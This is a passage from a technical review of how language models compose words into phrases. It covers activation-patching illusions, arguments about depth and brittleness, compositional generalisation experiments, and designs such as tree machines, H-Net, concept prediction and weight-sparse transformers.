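Patching the whole activation does not change the output, since the second coordinate stays at zero. Suppose a researcher instead patches only along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The two texts differ by √2 along this direction, so the patch adds √2 · *v* = (1, 1) to the activation for text B. The result is (0, 1), and the output changes because the patch has activated a pathway that is inactive for both texts. This change makes the diagonal seem to carry the information that distinguishes the texts.

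The researchers found a similar effect in a real model completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A direction inside one feed-forward network seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this network contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found another direction that passed further tests of whether the model uses it, so patching a subspace can work. They argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream than inside feed-forward networks.

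They had found the misleading direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that patching it produces the desired answer. This training favours directions with large effects, whether or not the model normally uses them. Other researchers have disputed the dormant-pathway explanation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general account. If an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part add up to roughly the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction.

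The example above fits this rule. Patching along the diagonal changes the second coordinate by +1, and patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes it by −1. The two changes cancel, so patching the whole activation has no effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. When they patched the last activation before the output in Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews, a direction trained in the usual way changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire review. Most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models when they trained the method to match the effect of replacing the input. In deeper parts of the network, the usual method produced effects at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

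A large effect from a learned subspace is therefore weak evidence of localisation unless the researcher also reports the effect of the whole activation. This objection does not apply directly to the binding experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who patched whole activations. It also matters less for the edits McCoy and colleagues made to GPT-OSS, because they fitted their formula to the model's activations rather than to the effects of edits.

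### Where to find information and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used causal tracing, a form of patching, to find the layers that carry a fact as a model processes a sentence. The results did not indicate which layer's weights to edit to change the fact. An edit to an earlier or later layer could override the information that the traced layer carried.

Makelov and colleagues show that patching an activation along one direction is approximately equivalent to a common kind of edit to a layer's weights. This suggests that such an edit can make the model give a new answer by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that played no part in recalling the original fact.

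The same caution applies to sentence structure. Suppose an edit to layer 10 makes a model treat the cat as the chaser in "The dog chased the cat". The edit shows that later layers can use information about the chaser when layer 10 supplies it, but the unedited model might work out who chased whom in layer 6, or in several layers at once.

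## Whether training causes distributed composition, and whether that makes models brittle

Aljaafari and colleagues also conclude from their pooling experiments that next-token training gives models a reason to delay combining tokens, which would explain why they spread composition over many layers. They further conclude that this makes models fragile. Each claim needs its own evidence, because how reliably a model handles new inputs may not depend on when it combines tokens.

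### The argument that training delays composition

The explanation runs roughly like this:

1. Training scores a model only on its final predictions. It directly rewards information about the next token in the last layer, but not in earlier ones.
2. Tokenisers remove redundancy between neighbouring tokens, so pieces such as "m", "amm" and "al" share little information.
3. Merging tokens that share little information loses much of what they contain.
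4. A model therefore does best to carry each token forward separately and combine tokens gradually in later layers.

On this account, pooling does most harm in early layers because it forces the model to combine tokens too soon.

The training loss does not determine the depth at which a model combines tokens. The loss depends only on the last layer's output, but training adjusts every layer according to its effect on that loss. A model that forms "mammal" in layer 2 gets the same loss as one that forms it in layer 20 if their predictions are the same. Combining tokens early is useful, however, because later tokens also attend to the activation at "al", the last token of "mammal". An attention head in layer 10 can use only what the first nine layers have added to that activation, and no other token can attend to the last layer's output.

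The claim about tokenisers is only partly right. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with very small pieces of text and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a single token. This removes some redundancy, but it doesn't minimise the information that neighbouring tokens share, so earlier tokens still help to predict the next one. For example, "al" is far more likely than usual after "m" followed by "amm".

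Low redundancy also doesn't imply that merging tokens loses information needed for prediction. Suppose two tokens are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, so their redundancy is zero. If the next token depends only on whether the flips match, their average is enough to predict it, since it is ½ when they differ and 0 or 1 when they match. If the next token copies the first flip, the average doesn't identify it when the flips differ, which is half the time. The loss from merging therefore depends on what later predictions require.

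A transformer normally combines tokens through attention rather than by averaging them. Attention can add information about "m" and "amm" to the activation at "al" while leaving the activations at "m" and "amm" in place, so the model can form the word early without losing its pieces.

Aljaafari and colleagues also appeal to the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let *R_l* be the activations of all the tokens at layer *l*, let *Y* be the next token, and let *I* measure the information that two things share. Each layer is a function of the one before, so

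*I*(*Y*; *R₀*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *R₁*) ≥ … ≥ *I*(*Y*; *R_L*)

The total information about the next token cannot rise with depth, although the activation at one token can gain information from the others. The information can still become easier for later components to read. In the coin example, comparing a weighted sum of the two flips with a threshold cannot show whether they match, whatever the weights and threshold. Once a layer has computed a number that is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, a single weight is enough, though the amount of information about *Y* has not changed. The inequality holds for any network of this kind, whether it assembles words in layer 2 or layer 70, so it cannot show where composition happens.

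### Early, middle or late

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) provide more direct evidence. They gave Llama 3.1 70B school maths problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much this changed what later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on how the model processed later tokens. These layers still mattered for the current prediction, but they seemed to adjust it largely independently of one another. Most of the integration that later tokens depend on therefore seems to happen in the first half.

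Another of their experiments gives some support to the idea of delay. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's activation with an uninformative average, at each layer in turn. In a simple arithmetic problem, every token remained important until about the middle of the network, so the model had apparently not finished combining the numbers in its first few layers. But replacing an activation removes both the token's own identity and anything already composed there, so the result doesn't show which of these the model still needed.

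If models solved problems by combining intermediate results layer by layer, harder problems should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues found that models did not use more layers for harder maths problems or for questions with more steps. They take this to suggest that deeper models spread the same kind of computation over more layers. Models may also answer some questions without separate internal steps, as Khandelwal and Pavlick's film-director example suggested. Neither explanation requires the training objective to reward delay.

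### Objective or architecture

Aljaafari and colleagues are inconsistent about the cause. In their abstract, they say it is the training objective. Elsewhere, they note that fine-tuning reduced the harm from pooling without eliminating it, and conclude that the limitation is "architectural rather than training". Standard fine-tuning changes neither the architecture nor the basic task of predicting tokens, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

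A better experiment would train four models from scratch, one for each combination of two objectives and two architectures, with the same data, tokeniser and size. Researchers could then replace the pieces of a word with the model's own activation for the whole word, layer by layer, and find the depth at which this stops hurting the model's performance. If the objective causes the delay, changing it should shift that depth in both architectures. A further variation would score the model's predictions at every layer, which should make composition happen earlier if scoring only the last layer delays it.

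Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) come closest to such an experiment in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*. They trained two models with 160 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. One learned to predict the next token, and the other was a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens throughout a text and generates text over several rounds of refinement. The researchers then measured the average cosine similarity between the activations of different layers.

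| Training objective | First four layers | Last four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.818 | 0.829 |
| Masked tokens | 0.877 | 0.787 |

The training objective evidently affects which layers do similar work. Early layers changed the activations more in the next-token model than in the diffusion model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that next-token training encourages early layers mainly to pass tokens forward. However, similarity does not measure composition, and a layer can change an activation a lot without combining any words. Diffusion models also normally let tokens attend to later ones, so some of the difference may come from the direction of attention rather than from the loss.

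Training from scratch matters because a new objective may leave much of a trained model's old structure in place. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares three larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 learned to predict the next token, LLaDA learned by diffusion from the start, and Dream-7B began with Qwen2.5's weights and then had diffusion training. Dream's layers still resembled one another in nearly the same pattern as Qwen's, while LLaDA's pattern was very different. The sensitivity to pooling that survived fine-tuning could likewise be left over from the original training, in which case it would not be evidence about the architecture.

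### From distributed composition to brittleness

The argument for fragility starts from the claim that composition is spread over many layers:

1. Because models combine tokens over many layers, merging a constituent's tokens at any one layer lowers their accuracy.
2. A model that is this sensitive to merging has no stable representation of the constituent.
3. Without stable representations, a model will be unreliable when its input is noisy or arranges familiar parts in a new way.

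Pooling is a weak test of stable representations, as earlier sections explain. Even if it were a perfect test, its results would not show that models are brittle in practice, meaning that they fail on real inputs. Accuracy after pooling measures how sensitive a model is to a researcher averaging its activations, and nothing a user types has that effect.

A model could be robust to mean pooling but fail on new phrases, or the reverse. Suppose one model works like Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book, storing a single fixed vector for every phrase it knows and copying that vector to each of the phrase's tokens. Averaging identical vectors changes nothing, so this model would be very robust to mean pooling, but it would fail on every new phrase. Suppose another model keeps each word at its own token and marks its role relative to its neighbours. Averaging would scramble this information, but the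 model might still handle every new sentence correctly.

GPT-OSS has distributed structure without obvious brittleness. McCoy and colleagues found that it spreads information about roles across tokens, yet it performed well on the tasks they used. To show that distribution causes failures, researchers would need to compare a set of models and check whether those with more distributed composition do worse on new combinations, after allowing for differences in general ability.

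### How a compositional code can fail on new combinations

McCoy and colleagues consider why models sometimes fail on new combinations if the models' activations are so well organised. They cite Kim and Linzen's 2020 experiments with COGS, in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network that used the same "hedgehog" vector in every role, and combined it with the same object role it used for other nouns, should have handled these sentences correctly.

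Their suggested explanation is that a network may develop compositional representations only for the pairs of words and roles that it meets in training. They illustrate this with the word2vec analogy between "king" and "queen". A two-dimensional version might look like this, with the first number for royalty and the second for gender:

| Word | Vector if training includes every word | Vector if training omits "queen" |
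|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| woman | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| king | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| queen | (1, −1) | (0.3, 0.8) |

In the middle column, (1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) gives (1, −1), the vector for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, so if "queen" never appears in the training text, its vector stays at its random starting point, here (0.3, 0.8), even though the other three vectors are as orderly as before.

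A transformer uses the same weights to process "hedgehog" wherever the word appears, so it is not a lookup table. McCoy and colleagues therefore present the example as a possibility in principle, and leave to future work whether something similar happens in larger networks. Their formula succeeded on held-out pairs, but this doesn't settle the question, because the networks' training data probably included those pairs.

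One could test the explanation by withholding a pair, such as "hedgehog" as object, from the network's own training. If the activation for that pair was far from the formula's prediction, the network would have failed to encode it. If the activation was close to the prediction but the answer was still wrong, the fault would lie in later processing. The second kind of failure seems to have occurred in Kobayashi's transformer, which failed on new tasks although its activations contained the relevant variables.

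### Why the choice of training examples matters

The early failures involved small networks. *CompoST* (2025) reports that Lake and Baroni's 2018 experiments with SCAN found that recurrent networks succeeded only when the test commands closely resembled the training commands. Later studies reported related problems in convolutional networks and in BERT. More recent experiments that systematically varied the training data suggest that the combinations it contains matter a great deal.

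Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained simple feed-forward networks on families of tasks. Each task combined a few modules from a larger stock, and each module was a weight matrix. With weights *z_k* for the chosen modules *Θ_k*, the correct output for an input *x* was

*f*(*x*) = *Ω* ReLU(Σ_k *z_k* *Θ_k* *x*)

where *Ω* is a matrix common to all tasks. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly: there are 906,192 ways to choose six modules from 32. Networks that memorised every combination would have to grow just as fast, but Redhardt's team proved that a network can approximate the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

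Making networks larger and training them on more tasks led them to succeed on module combinations withheld from training. When tasks combined 16 modules three at a time, a linear decoder could also recover the modules from the successful networks' hidden activations, explaining at least 90 per cent of the variation. This held even when the networks had to infer the task from a few examples and a linear decoder could not recover the modules from the input. These networks spread the information over many neurons and generalised well, which is direct evidence against the idea that distributing information this way makes a network brittle.

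Success depended on which combinations of modules the training tasks covered. Every module had to appear, and no group of modules could appear only with each other. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found a similar dependence in vision models. More varied combinations of concepts improved generalisation, while adding more data alone did not. Variety pushed the models towards representing each combination as the sum of its concepts' vectors. The pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

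Simple algebra shows why coverage would matter for such a code. Take the four colours and four shapes in Thorpe's example, and suppose that the vector for a red circle is red + circle. If the network has learned three of the combinations, they determine the fourth:

red circle = red square + blue circle − blue square

Seven well-chosen combinations are enough to determine all sixteen. But suppose that red and green appear only with squares and triangles, and that blue and white appear only with circles and stars. Adding any vector *v* to both red and green and subtracting it from both square and triangle would leave all eight training combinations unchanged, but would shift the vector for a red circle by *v*. The training data therefore don't determine the vector for a red circle, even though the code is additive for every combination in them. This is one way McCoy and colleagues' explanation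 could be right.

### When a new combination is not really new

A test can also make a model look more compositional than it is. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to six-letter strings. The functions included *filter*, which keeps only the vowels, and *mode*, which returns the most frequent letter.

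Applying *filter* and then *mode* to "banana" gives "a", and so does the reverse order. For "pepper", the first order gives "e" and the reverse gives nothing, because the most frequent letter is "p". A model that has learned one order can therefore often get the other right by treating it as the same function, without composing anything. Accuracy was 4 per cent when none of the test sequences had such a near-equivalent in the training data, and 70 per cent when all of them did.

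These figures are for *direct* models, which learn only from final answers. In a cleaner test, each function used a random table to replace every letter with another, so different sequences almost never had the same effect. Direct models then scored zero on new sequences, even when a sequence had only two functions. Step-by-step models, which also learn to write out intermediate results, scored nearly 100 per cent. Models with 12 layers instead of three showed similar trends, so a lack of depth does not seem to explain the failure.

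Pruthi and colleagues found that step-by-step models had weaknesses too. They measured how far the training and test sequences differed in where each function appeared, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each position, it is

*D* = Σ_i *P*_test(*i*) log(*P*_test(*i*) / *P*_train(*i*))

where *P*(*i*) is the share of sequences with function *i* in that position. It is zero if the shares are the same and infinite if a test uses a function in a position where it never appeared in training. As the divergence increased, accuracy fell steadily in both kinds of model.

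Larger language models showed some of the same dependence. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs, it improved substantially on new programs that did the same job as programs in its training set, but only slightly on programs that did something new. They had less control over this test because the programs came from an existing benchmark and differed in other ways.

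*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) reports a failure with a more capable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 2025. Zhang et al. trained the model by reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one task, the model had to classify many short items and answer questions about the whole collection. Its performance improved much less on the longer versions than on the training tasks.

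They also trained the model inside a harness, a program that stores the long text and lets the model write code to send short pieces to separate model calls. Performance on long tasks then closely followed performance on short ones. Each call received the kind of short input that the model could already handle, even though the whole task was new. Long inputs are hard for models for reasons other than composition, so this is weaker evidence than the function experiments. Still, changing how the same transformer received the task removed much of the problem.

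All these failures come from small models or models no longer at the frontier, so they are a poor guide to how often current systems fail. They are more useful for identifying causes. Pruthi's direct models went from 4 to 70 per cent with the same architecture and objective when only the training combinations changed. An explanation based on how next-token training distributes composition over layers would have to account for that difference.

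### Whether models learn the parts first

If a model builds complex skills from simpler ones, it should usually learn the simpler ones first. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at different stages of training. One simple task was to turn "run" into "running", another was to put a word in capitals, and a task combining the two was to turn "run" into "RUNNING".

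In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved a task about the first letter of a word, so these exceptions may be due to how the models handled that task.

Models usually learn simpler skills before the composite tasks that combine them. This order is consistent with models assembling skills from parts, but doesn't prove that they do. Suppose a skill counts as learned at 80 per cent accuracy, and a model gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time. If errors in the two steps are independent, it will get both right only about 72 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the composite task will therefore reach the threshold later, even if the model learned that task separately and never used the simpler skills.

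Liu and colleagues also used the learning curves of tasks with similar internal vectors to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training. When they used only simple tasks, the average prediction error rose by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks therefore seem to share a requirement that their parts lack, possibly the ability to chain two operations. If so, a model that can do both parts may still have to learn to combine them.

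### Graceful degradation

An older view holds that distributed representations make networks less fragile. In the 1980s, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton described *graceful degradation*, in which a damaged or noisy network gets worse gradually instead of failing all at once. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a symbol system implemented in a neural network could have this advantage over one made of discrete symbols. The simulation by Stewart and colleagues degraded gracefully, losing little accuracy until half of its neurons were gone.

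The benefit of distribution comes from redundancy. If 100 neurons each carry the same signal with independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise to a tenth. If a model has three usable copies of a fact and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being damaged, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent. But spreading a computation over successive steps can make it less reliable. If processing a phrase requires 20 steps and each works 99 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works about 82 per cent of the time.

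The robustness of composition spread over layers depends on whether the layers do overlapping work or each do something necessary. Experiments that skip layers suggest a mixture. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a test of general knowledge but a larger effect on maths. On school maths problems, Goel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 kept 82 per cent of its original performance with two layers skipped and 42 per cent with four, while LLaDA kept 94 per cent with six skipped. The two models also differ in their training data, so the training objective may not be the only reason for the gap.

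A model can also tolerate one kind of damage and be very sensitive to another. Conzelmann and colleagues compressed LLaDA and Llama 3.1 8B by storing each weight in three bits. Accuracy on the same kind of maths problem fell by 1.8 per cent for LLaDA and 64.7 per cent for Llama. But LLaDA depended heavily on one coordinate. When the researchers removed its most active coordinate, its accuracy fell from 83 per cent to zero and it began to repeat the same word. Removing Llama's most active coordinate reduced its accuracy by only 4 points.

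## Architectures and training objectives that encourage composition

Most of the models described so far could compose words in any way that lowered their training loss. Some researchers instead design the network or its training so that part of composition is explicit or happens in a known place. They usually want a model that handles new combinations better or is easier to understand, and a design can achieve one without the other. Many designs also add parse trees, parameters or computation, any of which could raise scores even if localisation did not help.

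### Building in fillers and roles

The most direct approach is to make a network compute with tensor product representations instead of leaving it to learn something similar. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a spatial reasoning model that stores pairs of entities and relations by adding their tensor products to a memory matrix, and retrieves them by unbinding.

Tree machines can also rearrange the structures they store. *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (2023) introduced the Differentiable Tree Machine, in which each position in a binary tree is a role and the word at that position is the filler. The machine can take a tree's left branch, take its right branch, or join two trees under a new root. At each step, a transformer called the agent gives each of these three operations a weight, and the machine blends their results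 according to those weights. Blending lets training adjust the agent's choices gradually, which would be impossible if the agent had to pick a single operation.

The number of possible positions doubles with each level of a tree, so full tensor products soon exhaust a computer's memory. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by storing only the filled positions, each with a number. In a tree for "dogs chase cats", the root is at position 1, "dogs" at 2, the verb phrase at 3, "chase" at 5 and "cats" at 7. To take the right branch of a tree, whatever words it contains, the model keeps the odd positions above 1 and halves them, rounding down. In this example, the verb phrase moves to 1, "chase" to 2 and "cats" to 3.

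A more efficient way of summarising trees for the agent reduced the parameter count from 72 million to 1 million in the new version and made it run about 13 times as fast. The table compares it with an ordinary transformer. Soulos and colleagues trained both from scratch and report the best of five runs.

| Test | Transformer | Tree machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and logical forms, unseen words | 0% | 100% |
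| Sentences and logical forms, unseen tree positions | 0% | 100% |
| Translating programs, unseen variable name | 3% | 61% |
| SCAN, word seen in only one training example | 8% | 99% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 7% | 75% |
| SCAN, familiar words in very different combinations | 2% | 3% |
| Database queries, ordinary test | 88% | 73% |
| Database queries, new sentence templates | 79% | 20% |

We would expect a machine that moves parts of a tree without regard to their content to succeed with new words, as this one did. Some of that success may also come from the random noise the researchers added to the word vectors during training, which they found was important.

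The tree machine's result on longer sequences depended on extra supervision. It scored 75 per cent when a parser had converted SCAN's outputs into trees, but only 6 per cent without the parser, about the same as the transformer. Its accuracy on unseen words stayed at 98 per cent without the parser, so its advantage there does not depend on parse trees.

The machine failed to generalise to very different combinations of familiar words, which is the kind of generalisation that composition is supposed to explain. Soulos and colleagues note that the agent is itself a transformer and may generalise as badly as other transformers. Correct tree operations are of little use if the agent applies them in the wrong order. The database task was a harsh test because it used questions in everyday English and had only about 500 training examples, but the ordinary transformer did better on it.

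The design should make the model easier to interpret, since each step uses operations with known meanings. In practice, however, no operation's weight quite reaches zero, so every step is a mixture of all the operations.

### Learning where to merge

Aljaafari and colleagues merged tokens in models that had never learned to work with merged vectors. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, trained a model called H-Net to merge its own input, starting from bytes, which in English are mostly single letters. It works in four steps:

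1. A small encoder produces a vector for each byte.
2. A router estimates whether a new unit begins at each byte.
3. The model keeps only the vectors at these boundaries and passes them to the main network, which has most of the parameters.
4. The model spreads the main network's outputs back over the bytes, adds the encoder's original vectors, and uses a small decoder to predict the next byte.

For byte *t*, the router computes

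*p_t* = ½(1 − cos(*q_t*, *k_{t−1}*))

where *q_t* and *k_{t−1}* are linear transformations of the vectors for that byte and the one before. It places a boundary wherever *p_t* is at least ½, which happens when the two transformed vectors are at right angles or point further apart. An additional loss term keeps the average unit close to a chosen length. The main network can also be another H-Net, which merges the units again.

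H-Net keeps one vector per unit, much like last-token pooling, which made Llama3-8B lose nearly all its definitions in the early layers. This works in H-Net because training teaches the encoder to put the information the main network needs into the vectors that are kept, and because the decoder still receives the vector for every byte. A network can therefore learn to do most of its processing on merged units, even though merging badly damages some networks not trained for it.

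Hwang and colleagues trained every model on the same text, with almost the same amount of computation per byte. The table shows average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks at two scales.

| Model | Parameters | Smaller scale | Larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with ordinary tokens | 760M / 1.3B | 53.3 | 55.5 |
| H-Net, fixed groups of six bytes | 850M | 51.6 | not tested |
| H-Net, boundaries at spaces | 850M / 1.6B | 53.4 | 57.1 |
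| H-Net, learned boundaries, one level | 680M / 1.3B | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, learned boundaries, two levels | 870M / 1.6B | 55.5 | 58.2 |

Where the boundaries fall clearly matters, since fixed groups did worst. Learning the boundaries at one level was no better overall than splitting at spaces, although the model that learned them had fewer parameters. Learning them at two levels beat a model of about the same size that split at spaces, by 2.1 points at the smaller scale and 1.1 at the larger. More parameters alone don't explain the result, because a byte-level mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, did far worse with a similar number of parameters and the same computation.

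However, H-Net's units are small, averaging seven bytes in the two-level model. They include words and short groups of words like "the backbone" and "such as". The main network, an ordinary transformer, still has to combine these into clauses and sentences. The boundaries show which letters the model has grouped, but not how it represents relations such as who chased whom.

H-Net is also more robust to misspelled text, but most of this improvement seems to come from reading individual letters rather than merging them. Hwang's team altered benchmark questions by, for example, dropping letters or changing capitals at random. At the smaller scale, the ordinary transformer kept about 20 per cent of its above-chance accuracy, a byte-level transformer that merged nothing kept 37 per cent, and the two-level H-Net kept 39 per cent.

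Merging bytes reduces the compute that byte-level models need. *Byte Language Models* (2026) found that byte-level models predicted text better than models with ordinary tokens at the same parameter count, but worse at the same training compute. Byte sequences are much longer than token sequences, and H-Net's merging removes most of that extra length before the sequence reaches its main network.

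The Byte Latent Transformer divides text into units differently, using a separate predictor to set boundaries according to how uncertain the next byte is. Hwang and colleagues considered it too complex to set up as a baseline, so their results do not show whether learned boundaries are better than uncertainty-based ones.

### Predicting groups of tokens

The largest test of merging that also changes the training objective is the Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026). The model has 8.9 billion parameters and trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. Its first 16 layers process ordinary tokens. It then averages each group of four activations into what the team calls a concept:

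*c_m* = ¼(*h*_{4*m*−3} + *h*_{4*m*−2} + *h*_{4*m*−1} + *h*_{4*m*})

An eight-layer module predicts the next concept from the earlier ones, using a weighted mixture of vectors from a learned vocabulary. The model adds this prediction to the token activations, and another 16 layers then predict the next token. Training penalises errors in both token and concept prediction.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) present the method in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. They also report that further training with it improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

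The Intern-NCP Team compared their model with OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data. Their model needed 51.3 per cent of the tokens to reach OLMo's loss at the end of the first training stage. Its average benchmark score after that stage was 49.04, compared with OLMo's 46.59. After a second stage, its lead shrank to 0.59 points, and it did slightly worse than OLMo on code.

Part of this advantage comes from size. In a controlled comparison over the first 200 billion tokens, the new model clearly beat an ordinary transformer that used the same computation, but only approached the training loss of one with the same number of parameters, which used more computation. The design saves about 15 per cent of the computation. The concept module, the extra connections between layers and the objective each reduced the loss. The extra connections could in principle help any transformer, so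 only some of the gain is due to merging or to predicting concepts.

The groups are not constituents either. In "The dog chased the cat.", the first group would be "The dog chased the", which separates "the" from "cat". Fixed groups hurt H-Net but apparently do little harm here, perhaps because 32 layers still process every token separately. A lower loss from such a model is evidence that it helps to predict further ahead, but not that constituents are the right units.

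Sentence-level models use units that match grammatical boundaries. The Intern-NCP Team describe the Large Concept Model, which predicts vectors in a space of sentence embeddings. Its main network works with whole sentences, while a separate network that produces the embeddings combines the words within each sentence.

### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's parts easier to separate. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

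The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. The model could do each task with its circuit alone and did much worse without it, so the behaviour was localised.

One task requires the model to bind the variable name "current" to the type "set" after the line "current = set()". An attention head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token for "set()". When a later prediction depends on the variable's type, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it. This mechanism uses only seven channels in two heads, and it resembles the lexical mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in ordinary language models.

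A localised mechanism can still generalise badly. Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Long nested lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. Sparsity let the researchers understand the cause of the failure but did not prevent it.

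Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Larger models balanced ability and interpretability better, but the researchers could not easily keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Understanding each of the three circuits they studied closely took roughly a day's work, and some concepts were still spread over several neurons.

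A possible compromise is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. In one preliminary test, Gao's team changed the sparse model's representation of which quotation mark had opened a string. When they mapped this change to the ordinary model's activations, that model became much more likely to close the string with the other kind of mark. The team also suggests combining sparse weights with mixture-of-experts routing.

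*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that people can explain many of a sparse model's nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. Explaining individual weights is a stricter standard than finding a small circuit, since a weight may belong to many circuits.

A design with lower overhead forces a model's predictions through a set of named concepts. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) report in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that this adds only a small, fixed overhead and works for both next-token and diffusion models. They can explain a generated token by the concepts that contributed to it. But a list of concepts does not show how they are related, so it may not make composition easier to follow.

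### The locality dial

*First Experiments with Localist Language Models* (Diederich, 2025) proposes a setting, λ, that controls how strongly training penalises attention between different blocks of text. A value of 1 is meant to produce a localised model and 0 an ordinary distributed one. The experiment used a two-layer transformer with 23 million parameters. The blocks are supposed to have distinct meanings, but in the experiment they were windows of five consecutive tokens.

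| λ | Attention entropy (bits) | Perplexity | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.36 | 8.51 | 79.4% |
| 0.8 | 7.01 | 9.81 | 76.6% |
| 0.6 | 7.14 | 4.65 | 84.7% |
| 0.4 | 7.17 | 4.67 | 84.9% |
| 0 | 7.18 | 4.66 | 84.1% |

The results offer little support for Diederich's conclusion that λ = 0.6 gives the best balance of interpretability and performance. Perplexity at this setting (lower means better predictions) differs from the ordinary model's by 0.01, while repeated runs of the same model varied by about 0.1. Attention is also hardly more local. Its entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention, is 7.14 bits (equivalent to attending evenly to about 141 tokens), compared with 7.18 bits (about 145 tokens) for the ordinary model. The only setting with much more concentrated attention, λ = 1, nearly doubled the perplexity.

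The accuracy figures are also hard to believe. A model this small, trained on 2.1 million tokens, should not predict 85 per cent of the words in new text. It may have had access to the words it was predicting, for instance if its attention could reach later tokens. Diederich says that users can adjust the dial without retraining, but the perplexities come from models trained separately at each setting. Even if the figures are right, the experiment concerns where attention goes, and concentrated attention does not show that any phrase has a localised representation.

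### Supplying the trees

Syntactic language models learn to generate a sentence's parse tree, usually written as brackets, along with its words. *Transformer Grammars* also restricts attention so that the model merges each completed phrase into a single vector, which localises the constituent at a known position.

Brackets make a sequence longer, and the additional computation might improve the results whatever the brackets mean. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) tested this by replacing real trees with trivial ones. For "Write an essay quickly", a tree that always branches left is

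( ( ( Write an ) essay ) quickly )

which groups "Write an" although it is not a phrase. Models trained on such trees predicted text less well than those trained on real trees and did much worse on tests of grammar. *Transformer Grammars* (2022) reports a similar result for distorted trees, though this was almost inevitable because the model's own operations depend on the trees.

These controls are good evidence that correct syntax matters and that the benefit does not come only from extra computation. They cannot separate the benefit of merging phrases from the benefit of having a parser identify them, which an ordinary model would have to do from text.

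Generating trees is also slow, and some models generate hundreds of candidate trees in parallel. *Tree-Planted Transformers* (Yoshida, Someya and Oseki, 2024) used parse trees only during training, to guide attention weights. The resulting models run as fast as ordinary transformers. They significantly outperformed both ordinary transformers and several tree-generating models on SyntaxGym, a set of grammar tests. A model therefore doesn't need to produce an explicit tree to get better at grammar, although its analysis is harder for people to read without one.

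A penalty on attention can also work in either direction. For two grammatically linked words *i* and *j*, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) defines

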